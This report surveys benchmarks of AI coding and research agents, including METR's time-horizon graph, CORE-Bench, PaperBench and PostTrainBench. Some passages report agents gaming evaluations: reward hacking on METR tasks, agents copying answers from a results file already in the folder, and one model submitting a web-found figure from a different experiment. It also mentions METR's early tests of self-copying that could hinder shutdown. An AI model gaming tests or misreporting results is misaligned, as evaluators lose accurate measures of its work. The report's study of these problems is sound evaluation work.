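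Other organizations have nevertheless adopted FrontierCode. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists results from Cognition's second release, which scores a run zero if the agent looked up the solution online. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* includes a version of FrontierCode 2.0 as one of three equal parts of its index. Artificial Analysis scores a patch in that version zero if it fails a blocker and between 70% and 100% otherwise, so most of the score still depends on a single pass or fail.

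### Does pass/fail scoring cause saturation?

Dong and colleagues argue that many benchmarks appear saturated because they score each attempt only as pass or fail.

Pass-or-fail results on a few hundred tasks contain too little information to rank similar systems. On 1 September 2026, the top ten systems on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were within 3.6 points of each other, and no two of them differed by more than chance could explain. Two years earlier, the top ten had spanned 19.2 points and formed three distinct groups. The ten systems in 2026 together solved only 91% of the tasks, so some were still unsolved. The order of neighboring systems on the leaderboard is mostly noise. Applying the stricter SWE-ABS tests reversed 8 of the 18 neighboring pairs with different scores, but so did removing the same share of passes at random.

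This point is convincing for that leaderboard, but it does not explain why OpenAI thought progress had stopped. When Mythos Preview came out, it scored 13 points higher than Opus 4.6 under the same pass/fail scoring, so a coarse measure can still detect a large improvement.

Second, a pass gives no credit for doing better than the test requires. ALE-Bench uses 40 programming contests in which entrants look for the best solution they can find. Its normal scoring separates the top ten models into three groups. When Dong and colleagues instead counted an attempt as a pass if it matched the median human contestant, all ten fell into one group, although nearly half of all attempts had beaten that contestant. Requiring an attempt to match the contest winner separated the newest models again, but gave 89% of the earlier ones zero on every task.

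They propose a graded score for tasks that measure a quantity such as speed:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J/J₀) / log(J₁/J₀)))

G is 1 if the result passes the basic checks and 0 if it doesn't. J is the agent's result, J₀ is a simple baseline and J₁ is a strong reference solution. Suppose the baseline is the original program, with a speedup of 1, and the reference is an expert's version that runs 4 times as fast. An agent that makes the program twice as fast scores 0.5, one that matches the expert scores 1, and one that makes it 16 times as fast scores 2. The limit of 3 keeps one extraordinary result from dominating the average.

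Dong and colleagues tried this on 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench whose tests already measure a quantity but report only whether it crosses a threshold. In a task to speed up a financial calculation, every attempt by three leading models passed. The median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 but 1.3 times for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about the same as the reference solution. The evidence for an overall ranking was much weaker because each model had only three attempts per task.

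Graded scoring also applies to a limited range of tasks. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold, and Dong and colleagues found no such tasks in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified. Bug repairs usually have no natural scale to grade on. For these tasks, Dong and colleagues recommend better tests, more tasks, and grouping similar systems instead of ranking them exactly. On MLE-bench, the graded score ranked systems slightly less clearly than medals, which already separated the leading systems well.

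Speed is also hard to measure reliably. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the reference patches from three benchmarks in which agents speed up existing projects. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of cloud computer. The patches met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement every time in 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf. The median reference patch in SWE-Perf changed the running time by 0.03%, far less than the normal variation between runs.

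## METR's timed comparisons of AI agents with human experts

METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, so that one scale can cover both very weak and very strong models. Most other benchmark scores are percentages, which are hard to compare across benchmarks. A score of 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, for example, is not necessarily a greater achievement than a medal rate of 70% on MLE-bench. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used METR's method to compare 13 models from 2019 to 2025.

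METR's graph became some of the best-known evidence about AI progress. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, considers the graph the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI systems.

### From self-copying to AI research

METR began as ARC Evals, a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center. In 2023 it tested whether language models could acquire resources and copy themselves, since a model able to do both might be hard to shut down. It became independent in December 2023 and took its present name. In 2024 it put together a broader suite of tasks to test general autonomy, the ability to do long pieces of computer work without help.

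METR also turned to AI research and development (AI R&D) because automating it could speed up progress elsewhere. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which AI agents doing AI research compress many years of progress into months. AI developers have also named the ability to automate AI R&D as one to monitor. By late 2025, METR had combined its work on autonomy and AI R&D automation into one workstream, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

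### RE-Bench: a day of research engineering

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced in November 2024, consists of seven machine-learning engineering problems that should each take an expert about eight hours. The problems have no natural end point, so METR told its experts to get the best score they could. The experts and the agents work with the same tools, unlike in MLE-bench.

For their graph, Kwa and colleagues had to turn these scores into passes and failures. They set the pass mark for each problem at the average score of the people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. If the goal is to reduce a model's error, for example, an agent passes if its error is no higher than those people's average. An agent that gets most of the way there fails, just like one that makes no progress. In early 2025, the best agents were still below the human level on these problems,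 so they usually got no credit for their partial progress.

Agents passed the experts' average score, which is the pass mark, within about a year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives success rates from METR's public run logs of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. Pass-or-fail scoring on RE-Bench can therefore no longer separate the best models. Some of the experts also fell short of the average, and a 97% success rate doesn't show that Opus 4.6 could match the best of them, or an expert given a week.

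RE-Bench is also public. In March 2026 METR found that leaving out public tasks, about 15% of those behind its graph, makes little difference to most models but cut the overall estimate for Opus 4.6 by 40%, mainly because of the model's high scores on RE-Bench. The Opus 4.6 result therefore calls for caution. The model may have been trained on solutions, or it may be very good at this kind of work.

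### How METR times people

Kwa and colleagues studied how an agent's success changes with the length of a task, which RE-Bench alone can't show because its seven problems are all the same length. They mainly used 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection that covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. These tasks take humans from one minute to about 30 hours. The researchers added RE-Bench and wrote 66 very short tasks so that they could also measure weaker models such as GPT-2.

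| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor | 8 hours |

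The professionals who attempted the HCAST tasks had about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same environment as the agents, earned bonuses for succeeding and for being fast, and had their screens recorded to prevent cheating. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Kwa and colleagues used 286 of about 460 attempts. They had no usable success for 21 of the 97 HCAST tasks, so they estimated those times themselves.

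METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, which makes tasks look shorter than they are. If two people finish in an hour and three others give up after three hours, METR records an hour. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that accounting for failures lengthened the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

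Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR's contractors start each task without the knowledge of the code and the project's history that an employee usually has. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix some of METR's own software issues as the people who maintained the code did. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. METR acknowledges in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its times are probably too long for an expert who knows the project, and recommends reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

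These errors affect the level of the estimates much more than the trend. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, an error as large as the usual difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias that remains untested is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks longer than they appear and change the trend.

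### From success rates to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. Success became less common as tasks got longer, and the relationship was close: the average success rate on a task had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the human time. They then fitted a curve for each model, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

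chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2. The slope b describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/b)

A model with h = 120 minutes and a slope of b = 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, because 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25 and 0.25 × 120 = 30. With a slope of 0.5, its 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes. The best model in the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which corresponds to a slope of about 1.

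With that slope, the two-hour model's 99% horizon would be little more than a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more short tasks and would be very sensitive to faults in those tasks. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect agent could not reach 99%.

A time horizon measures how long tasks take human experts, though it is commonly misread as how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than the experts on tasks they complete. An agent's success varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR found that GPT-5, whose estimated horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who needs a particular job done therefore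 learns more from trying the agent on similar jobs than from its horizon.

The 50% horizons of newly released models doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, agents would reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

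METR also read failed runs to see how the failures differed between older and newer models. In 12 of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from November 2023, the agent kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32 failures. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting too early, though the tasks it failed were harder.

### How much depends on the curve

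*How to game the METR plot* objects that the method produces a steady exponential trend almost automatically. Suppose a suite contains ten tasks for every doubling of length, and better models solve longer tasks. Every ten more tasks solved will double the horizon, whether those tasks take people 20 minutes or 20 hours. If each new model solves a fixed number more tasks than the last, progress will appear exponential. The essay adds that METR mostly measures models it expects to advance the frontier, and that developers are working hard on this type of task.

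METR points out that an exponential fits the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola does. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because all three fits use horizons that come from the same curve. But the curve can't determine the pace of growth, since the horizons would have stopped growing if new models had stopped solving additional tasks. The human times also show how long the additional tasks take people, which a percentage score doesn't. An agent that goes from 20-minute to 20-hour tasks can do different work, even if it has solved only a few dozen more tasks.

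The shape of the curve also affects individual estimates. METR found that performance on very easy tasks strongly influences the fit. A few failures on these tasks flatten the slope, which makes the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In the earlier example, the 80% horizon of 30 minutes could become an hour from the same results.

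Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take humans 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

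Fithian's finding makes some of the early progress look less impressive. METR's revised estimates put GPT-4's time horizon at 3.6 minutes in November 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60 minutes in early 2025. Three of the four doublings between them fall below about 30 minutes, where Fithian found little increase in difficulty. The later growth is harder to discount this way because it all lies above 30 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours roughly a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

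### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic score, which most real work lacks. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this difference by listing 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, a novel situation or the need to coordinate with others in real time. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task a point for each kind that applied. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

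Each additional point of messiness lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. If that relationship stayed linear, a task scoring 9 would have a success rate about 47 percentage points below that of a task with an average score. This estimate is rough, because no task in the suite scored that high and messiness explained only a quarter of the variation. Kwa and colleagues put more weight on the trend over time. On tasks of under an hour, the agents' success rate rose by about 40 percentage points from the start of 2023 on both the tidier and the messier half. The researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks, though even these were tidier than the work in most jobs.

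METR partly agrees with its critics. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's job, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result, as its study of project maintainers found. Horizons also vary by subject. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) compared results from other benchmarks. Horizons for mathematics contests, science questions and programming ranged from 50 to more than 200 minutes and were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. The horizon for self-driving grew more slowly, doubling about 0.6 times a year.

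In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations convert other benchmark scores into METR's units and are not METR's own measurements. Even so, a gap of this size is not surprising, because familiarity with the code alone made METR's maintainers 5 to 18 times faster than its contractors, and messy work would widen the gap further. Naam's comparison is a strong argument against using the graph to predict how much of a company's daily research AI can take over, but a weaker one against the trend itself. However, Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations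 predict.

### Version 1.1 and the shortage of long tasks

By the end of 2025, the best agents could do most of the original tasks, most of which had taken people eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of its estimates, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

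| Model | First version | Version 1.1 | Confidence interval in version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

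The trend became steeper because estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the change mainly to the new mix of tasks. This dependence on task selection is a weakness of the method. Nobody has defined the full population of tasks that the suite is supposed to represent, so a different reasonable selection could give a different trend.

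The intervals are wide for the same reason. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and runs, and a model's result depends heavily on which long tasks are in the sample. These errors mostly affect all models together, because a suite that happens to have easy tasks raises every model's horizon. METR therefore trusts the growth rate more than any single estimate.

METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so the top of the scale rests largely on estimates of how long people would take. The problem grew when Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range runs from the length of Opus 4.5's horizon to more than a working week. Cotra, who works at METR, describes the benchmark as nearly saturated and doesn't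 take the 12-hour figure literally.

Cotra nevertheless changed a forecast because of the Opus 4.6 measurement. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with roughly a one in five chance of more than 40. By early March, these numbers looked much too conservative. The change seems sensible. The measurement was too noisy to determine the horizon of Opus 4.6 precisely, but even the lower part of the interval was evidence against slow progress.

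In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the graph might soon be obsolete. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

Reward hacking also distorts METR's estimates more when there are few long tasks. METR looks for it in every evaluation, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. Some of the tasks that METR revised or removed for version 1.1 had been easy to exploit. These checks are more thorough than those of most benchmarks, but an unnoticed trick on one long task still affects about 3% of the long tasks, where the estimates are already weakest.

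### Tasks that need judgment

In June 2026 METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a limit to what the model could do, but did not find one. Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview, and solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. However, it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

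METR began to use tasks aimed at such weaknesses. For Mythos 5.1, in September, METR used three:

- In Sunlight, the agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report.
- Budget NanoGPT Speedrun is a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible.
- Language Model Conceptual Argumentation tests reasoning about concepts.

The second has a result that a computer can check. The others depend much more on judgment.

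The November 2026 update to the time-horizon graph covers both kinds of work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and also write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) draws on a report in The Information and writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

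News reports have compared this with a doubling time of four months in the original graph. The original study's figure was about seven months for 2019 to 2025, and only the estimates for more recent models were close to four. Growth has therefore continued at about the same speed since 2024, nearly twice as fast as the 2019 to 2025 trend. If it continued from a horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, agents would reach one month of work in mid-2027, more than a year before the earliest date that Kwa and colleagues gave. This projection is subject to the same doubts about the lengths of long tasks.

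Models did worse on tasks where a computer can't check the answer. In one task, they had to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, states that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

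The count of zero "useful" designs is striking, since designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research and METR's staff are well qualified to judge it. But "useful" is a threshold, like a pass mark in RE-Bench, so the count doesn't show how close the designs came and may hide progress from one model to the next. The judges also all work for one organization, which has its own ideas about what makes a good evaluation. It would be more informative to have judges score the designs alongside ones by people, without knowing who wrote which.

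A likely cause of the difference is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that succeed. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check an answer at once. It is much harder to apply to decisions such as which research direction to take, because nobody may know for months whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree. Evaluation has the same problem. METR can run an agent on a coding task many times and score it automatically, but a researcher has to spend time on each design for a new evaluation. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the models' weak results on them.

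METR also now relies less on its own tasks. For Mythos 5.1, its main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, all supplied by Anthropic, and METR had ten working days to run its own tests on the model. METR concluded, mainly from the NanoGPT task and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on tasks with checkable results. It was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI R&D. The arrangement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before METR approved the final version. For a broader view, METR refers readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which draws on much more information from inside the company.

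## Reproducing papers and improving models

Reproducing a published result can mean two different jobs. If the researchers released their code, an agent has to install the right software, run the code and find the result in the output. If the agent has only the paper, it has to write the experiments itself. Benchmarks exist for both, and others test whether agents can improve a model or make a program faster.

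### Rerunning released code

Released code often fails to give the published results. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

CORE-Bench, from Princeton University, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of papers. It covers 90 papers in computer science, medicine and social science, 45 for developing agents and 45 for testing them. The agent answers questions about the output of a paper's code, such as a model's accuracy at a certain point in training or a value shown in a plot. It must answer every question in a task correctly to get credit for it.

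Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. At launch, GPT-4o scored highest, using CORE-Agent, a scaffold that the team adapted from the general-purpose AutoGPT.

| Level | What the agent receives | Best score, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The output of a successful run | 60.0% |
| Medium | The code and a file that installs the right software automatically | 57.8% |
| Hard | The code, the data and a README file with general instructions | 21.5% |

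The small difference between Easy and Medium suggests that agents had little trouble running code once the right software was in place. On the Hard level they had to install it themselves, and often got stuck repeatedly trying to install the same library. When Siegel and colleagues raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task, GPT-4o's score on the development papers rose only from 26% to 31%.

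### How one model went from 42% to 95.5%

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, written by a co-author of the benchmark in December 2025, declared the Hard level solved. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with the CORE-Agent scaffold, and it scored 78% when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code. Correcting the grading raised the score to 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks. By this count, the change of scaffold accounted for about two-thirds of the increase and the grading corrections for about one-third.

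The grading faults came from how the team allowed for chance. Some programs give slightly different results each time, so the team ran every program three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula gives m ± 4.97s. Accuracies of 80.1%, 80.5% and 80.9%, for example, give a range of about 78.5% to 82.5%. But 164 of the benchmark's 181 questions have answers that never vary, so s is zero and the interval is a single number. A tiny rounding difference could then count as an error. Some questions were also vague enough to have several reasonable answers.

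The team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed one that depended on a dataset no longer online. Nobody had noticed most of these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to encounter them. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard still shows both the automatic grader's score of 77.78% and the score of 95.5% after manual checks.

Later results make the scaffold's contribution less certain. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, read the agents' logs and found errors in 15 tasks. In 20 tasks, agents could take a shortcut, such as copying the answer from a results file that was already in the folder. The researchers corrected or removed these tasks and added ten new ones, which left 39 in the new version, v1.1. The scaffolds compare as follows on v1.1:

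| Model | CORE-Agent | Model maker's scaffold | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 89.7% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 92.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 94.9% | 84.6% |

For Opus 4.5, the gap between CORE-Agent and Claude Code is now only three tasks, compared with 16 in December. Some of the earlier gap may therefore have come from faulty tasks and grading that hurt CORE-Agent more. GPT-5.4's results show that the scaffold can still make a very large difference. In one task, a wrong file path left GPT-5.4's data folder empty. In CORE-Agent, the model searched the web for the paper's published result and submitted a figure from a different experiment. In OpenAI's Codex, it ran the code, traced a crash to a limit on file path length, changed one setting and got the right answer.

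### What a solved CORE-Bench means

The top agents also score close to 100% on v1.1, so their high scores did not depend on the shortcuts. These agents do nearly as well on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from engineering and physics.

But the papers in CORE-Bench are unusually easy to reproduce. Its developers took them from CodeOcean, a site where researchers publish code with everything needed to run it, and kept only those whose code ran in under 45 minutes and gave the expected results. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes this bias towards projects already known to be reproducible. In some fields, more than half of attempts to reproduce results fail even with the original code and data, so an agent that solves CORE-Bench might fail on many ordinary papers.

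Nadgir and colleagues also ran a small experiment on papers from outside CodeOcean. Five of them tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers, making 25 attempts with an agent and 25 without. Working without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the attempts without an agent hit the three-hour limit and none of those with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 attempts with an agent, the agent needed no help after someone started it.

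This is encouraging evidence that the skill carries over, though the people who timed themselves also wrote the study and knew when they had an agent. They measured time but did not check whether the final answers were right, which matters because agents judge their own work poorly. In repeated runs on v1.1, five agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

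### Rebuilding results from the paper alone

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, requires the agent to write all the code for a paper's experiments. The agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors. It may use the internet, but not the authors' own code or anyone else's reproduction. The 20 papers come from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference in the field.

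The agent must also supply a script that runs everything. The grader copies the agent's work to a clean computer and runs the script there, so the agent can't just type in the published numbers. Starace and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for this step, but the agents' scripts took 5.5 minutes on average, which suggests that the agents had rebuilt little of the experiments.

PaperBench grades each attempt to reproduce a paper against a rubric, because few attempts reproduce a whole paper and a single pass or fail would give almost every agent zero. The rubric is a tree of requirements. The whole paper is at the top and branches into its main contributions, which branch into smaller parts until each requirement is specific enough for an expert to check within 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these final requirements. OpenAI wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, which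 took several weeks per paper.

Each final requirement is a pass or a fail. Some concern whether the code is correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results match the paper. The score of each larger part is the weighted average of the parts below it:

score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here s is the score of each smaller part and w is its weight. Suppose a paper introduces a faster training method and compares it with an older one. A very small rubric might look like this:

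| Contribution | Requirement | Weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method (weight 3) | The code for the method is correct | 1 | Pass |
| | The training run finishes | 1 | Pass |
| | Training is as fast as the paper reports | 2 | Fail |
| Comparison (weight 1) | The code for the older method is correct | 1 | Pass |
| | The comparison runs | 1 | Fail |
| | The older method is slower, as reported | 2 | Fail |

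The new method scores (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.5 and the comparison scores (1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. The whole attempt scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.25) / 4 = 0.4375, or about 44%, although it reproduced none of the results.

### A language model as judge

An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt, so OpenAI uses a language model as the judge. For each requirement, the judge reads the paper, the rubric and the ten files that seem most relevant. Grading an attempt costs about $66 with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

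Starace and colleagues tested the judge by grading attempts at five papers by hand. The judge agreed with the human graders on 83% of requirements. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected requirements, was also 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The larger o1 model scored 0.84 and cost $830 to grade each attempt.

An error rate of 17% is less serious than it sounds, because a paper has more than 400 final requirements on average and random mistakes partly cancel out. Mistakes won't cancel out if the judge tends to accept code that looks right but doesn't work. Every score will then be too high, and agents that write more convincing code will gain the most. The check of the judge's accuracy also covered only five papers and attempts from early 2025. Starace and colleagues recommend testing judges on work designed to fool them.

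OpenAI also offers a cheaper version of PaperBench, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. This is a poor substitute for running the code. In the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark, and its two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.48 across papers.

### Agents and PhD researchers

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest in OpenAI's main test, at 21.0%. o1 scored 13.2%, and the other four models scored 6% or less. Most models stopped early, with a message that they had finished or had hit a problem they couldn't solve. A second scaffold prevented early stopping and prompted the models to work in small steps. This raised o1's score to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 16.1%, so the ranking of the two models depended on the scaffold.

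OpenAI also recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. Three of them worked separately on each of four papers, and after a week only the person with the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers with full results, the best attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, while o1 averaged 26.6%. o1 was ahead at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it improved little after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours.

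The comparison favors the people in one respect, because OpenAI used the best of three human attempts but averaged o1's runs. The people who scored 41.4% were also allowed to use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Because the score covers only three papers, it is a rough guide to what a skilled researcher could do in 2025.

### Newer scores and what partial credit hides

PaperBench scores have risen since then, but the newer figures are hard to compare with the original ones. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2-Codex had the highest score of any OpenAI model on a subset of ten papers. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That would be three times the best launch score if it covers the full benchmark, but it would mean much less if it covers only Code-Dev, for example. The papers and most of their code have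 been public since 2024, so newer models may have learned from them. In July 2026, OpenAI left PaperBench out of a revised set of tests for AI self-improvement.

The best recent evidence comes from *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a similar benchmark with 93 tasks from many scientific fields. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 59.1%, but it reached 90%, the level that counts as a full reproduction, on only 13 tasks (14.0%). Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 58.2% and reached that level on 12.9% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 73% for modeling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation, the stage where the results have to hold up.

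*PRBench* (March 2026) found an even larger difference. The best agent scored 34% overall on 30 physics papers, but no agent reproduced any paper from start to finish. The agents understood the methods fairly well but usually failed to get the right data.

Partial credit is useful because without it every agent in PRBench would have scored zero, and readers couldn't tell which were improving. But a score of 59% is easy to misread as reproducing 59% of papers. The rate of full reproductions better shows how far agents can replace people in this work, because a researcher who needs to know whether a result holds gains little from an attempt that stops just short of producing it. A 90% threshold is also imperfect, since some rubrics probably contain requirements that are unclear or that the judge grades incorrectly.

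### Training a small model

Some benchmarks give the agent something to improve and measure the gain, so they don't need judges or partial credit. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that can only continue text into a useful assistant. The agent receives one of four small open models, one of seven target tests and ten hours on one H100, a powerful graphics processor. It has to find or create training data, choose a method, train the model and submit the result.

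At launch, the models tuned by the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' own developers. Clark reports that the best agents in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 25% to 28%.

Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports separate results for several of the small models. The table below shows the results for Qwen3-4B, which scores a weighted average of 4.5% before any post-training.

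| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
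| HumanEval (short functions) | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the untrained model and the developer's version. This figure can't be compared directly with the 25% to 28% from April, which averages all four models. The results varied widely by task. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer's version at using software tools, where a model mostly has to learn a strict format, but did far worse on open-ended requests.

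The developers had much more time and computing power than the agents. But they had to produce one model that did many things well, while the agents could train a separate model for each test. Matching the developers' score on one test is therefore a smaller achievement than building an equally good assistant.

More structured scaffolds may raise the scores further. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several that have already done so, including DataMaster, which keeps a tree of the datasets the agent has tried and a record of what worked.

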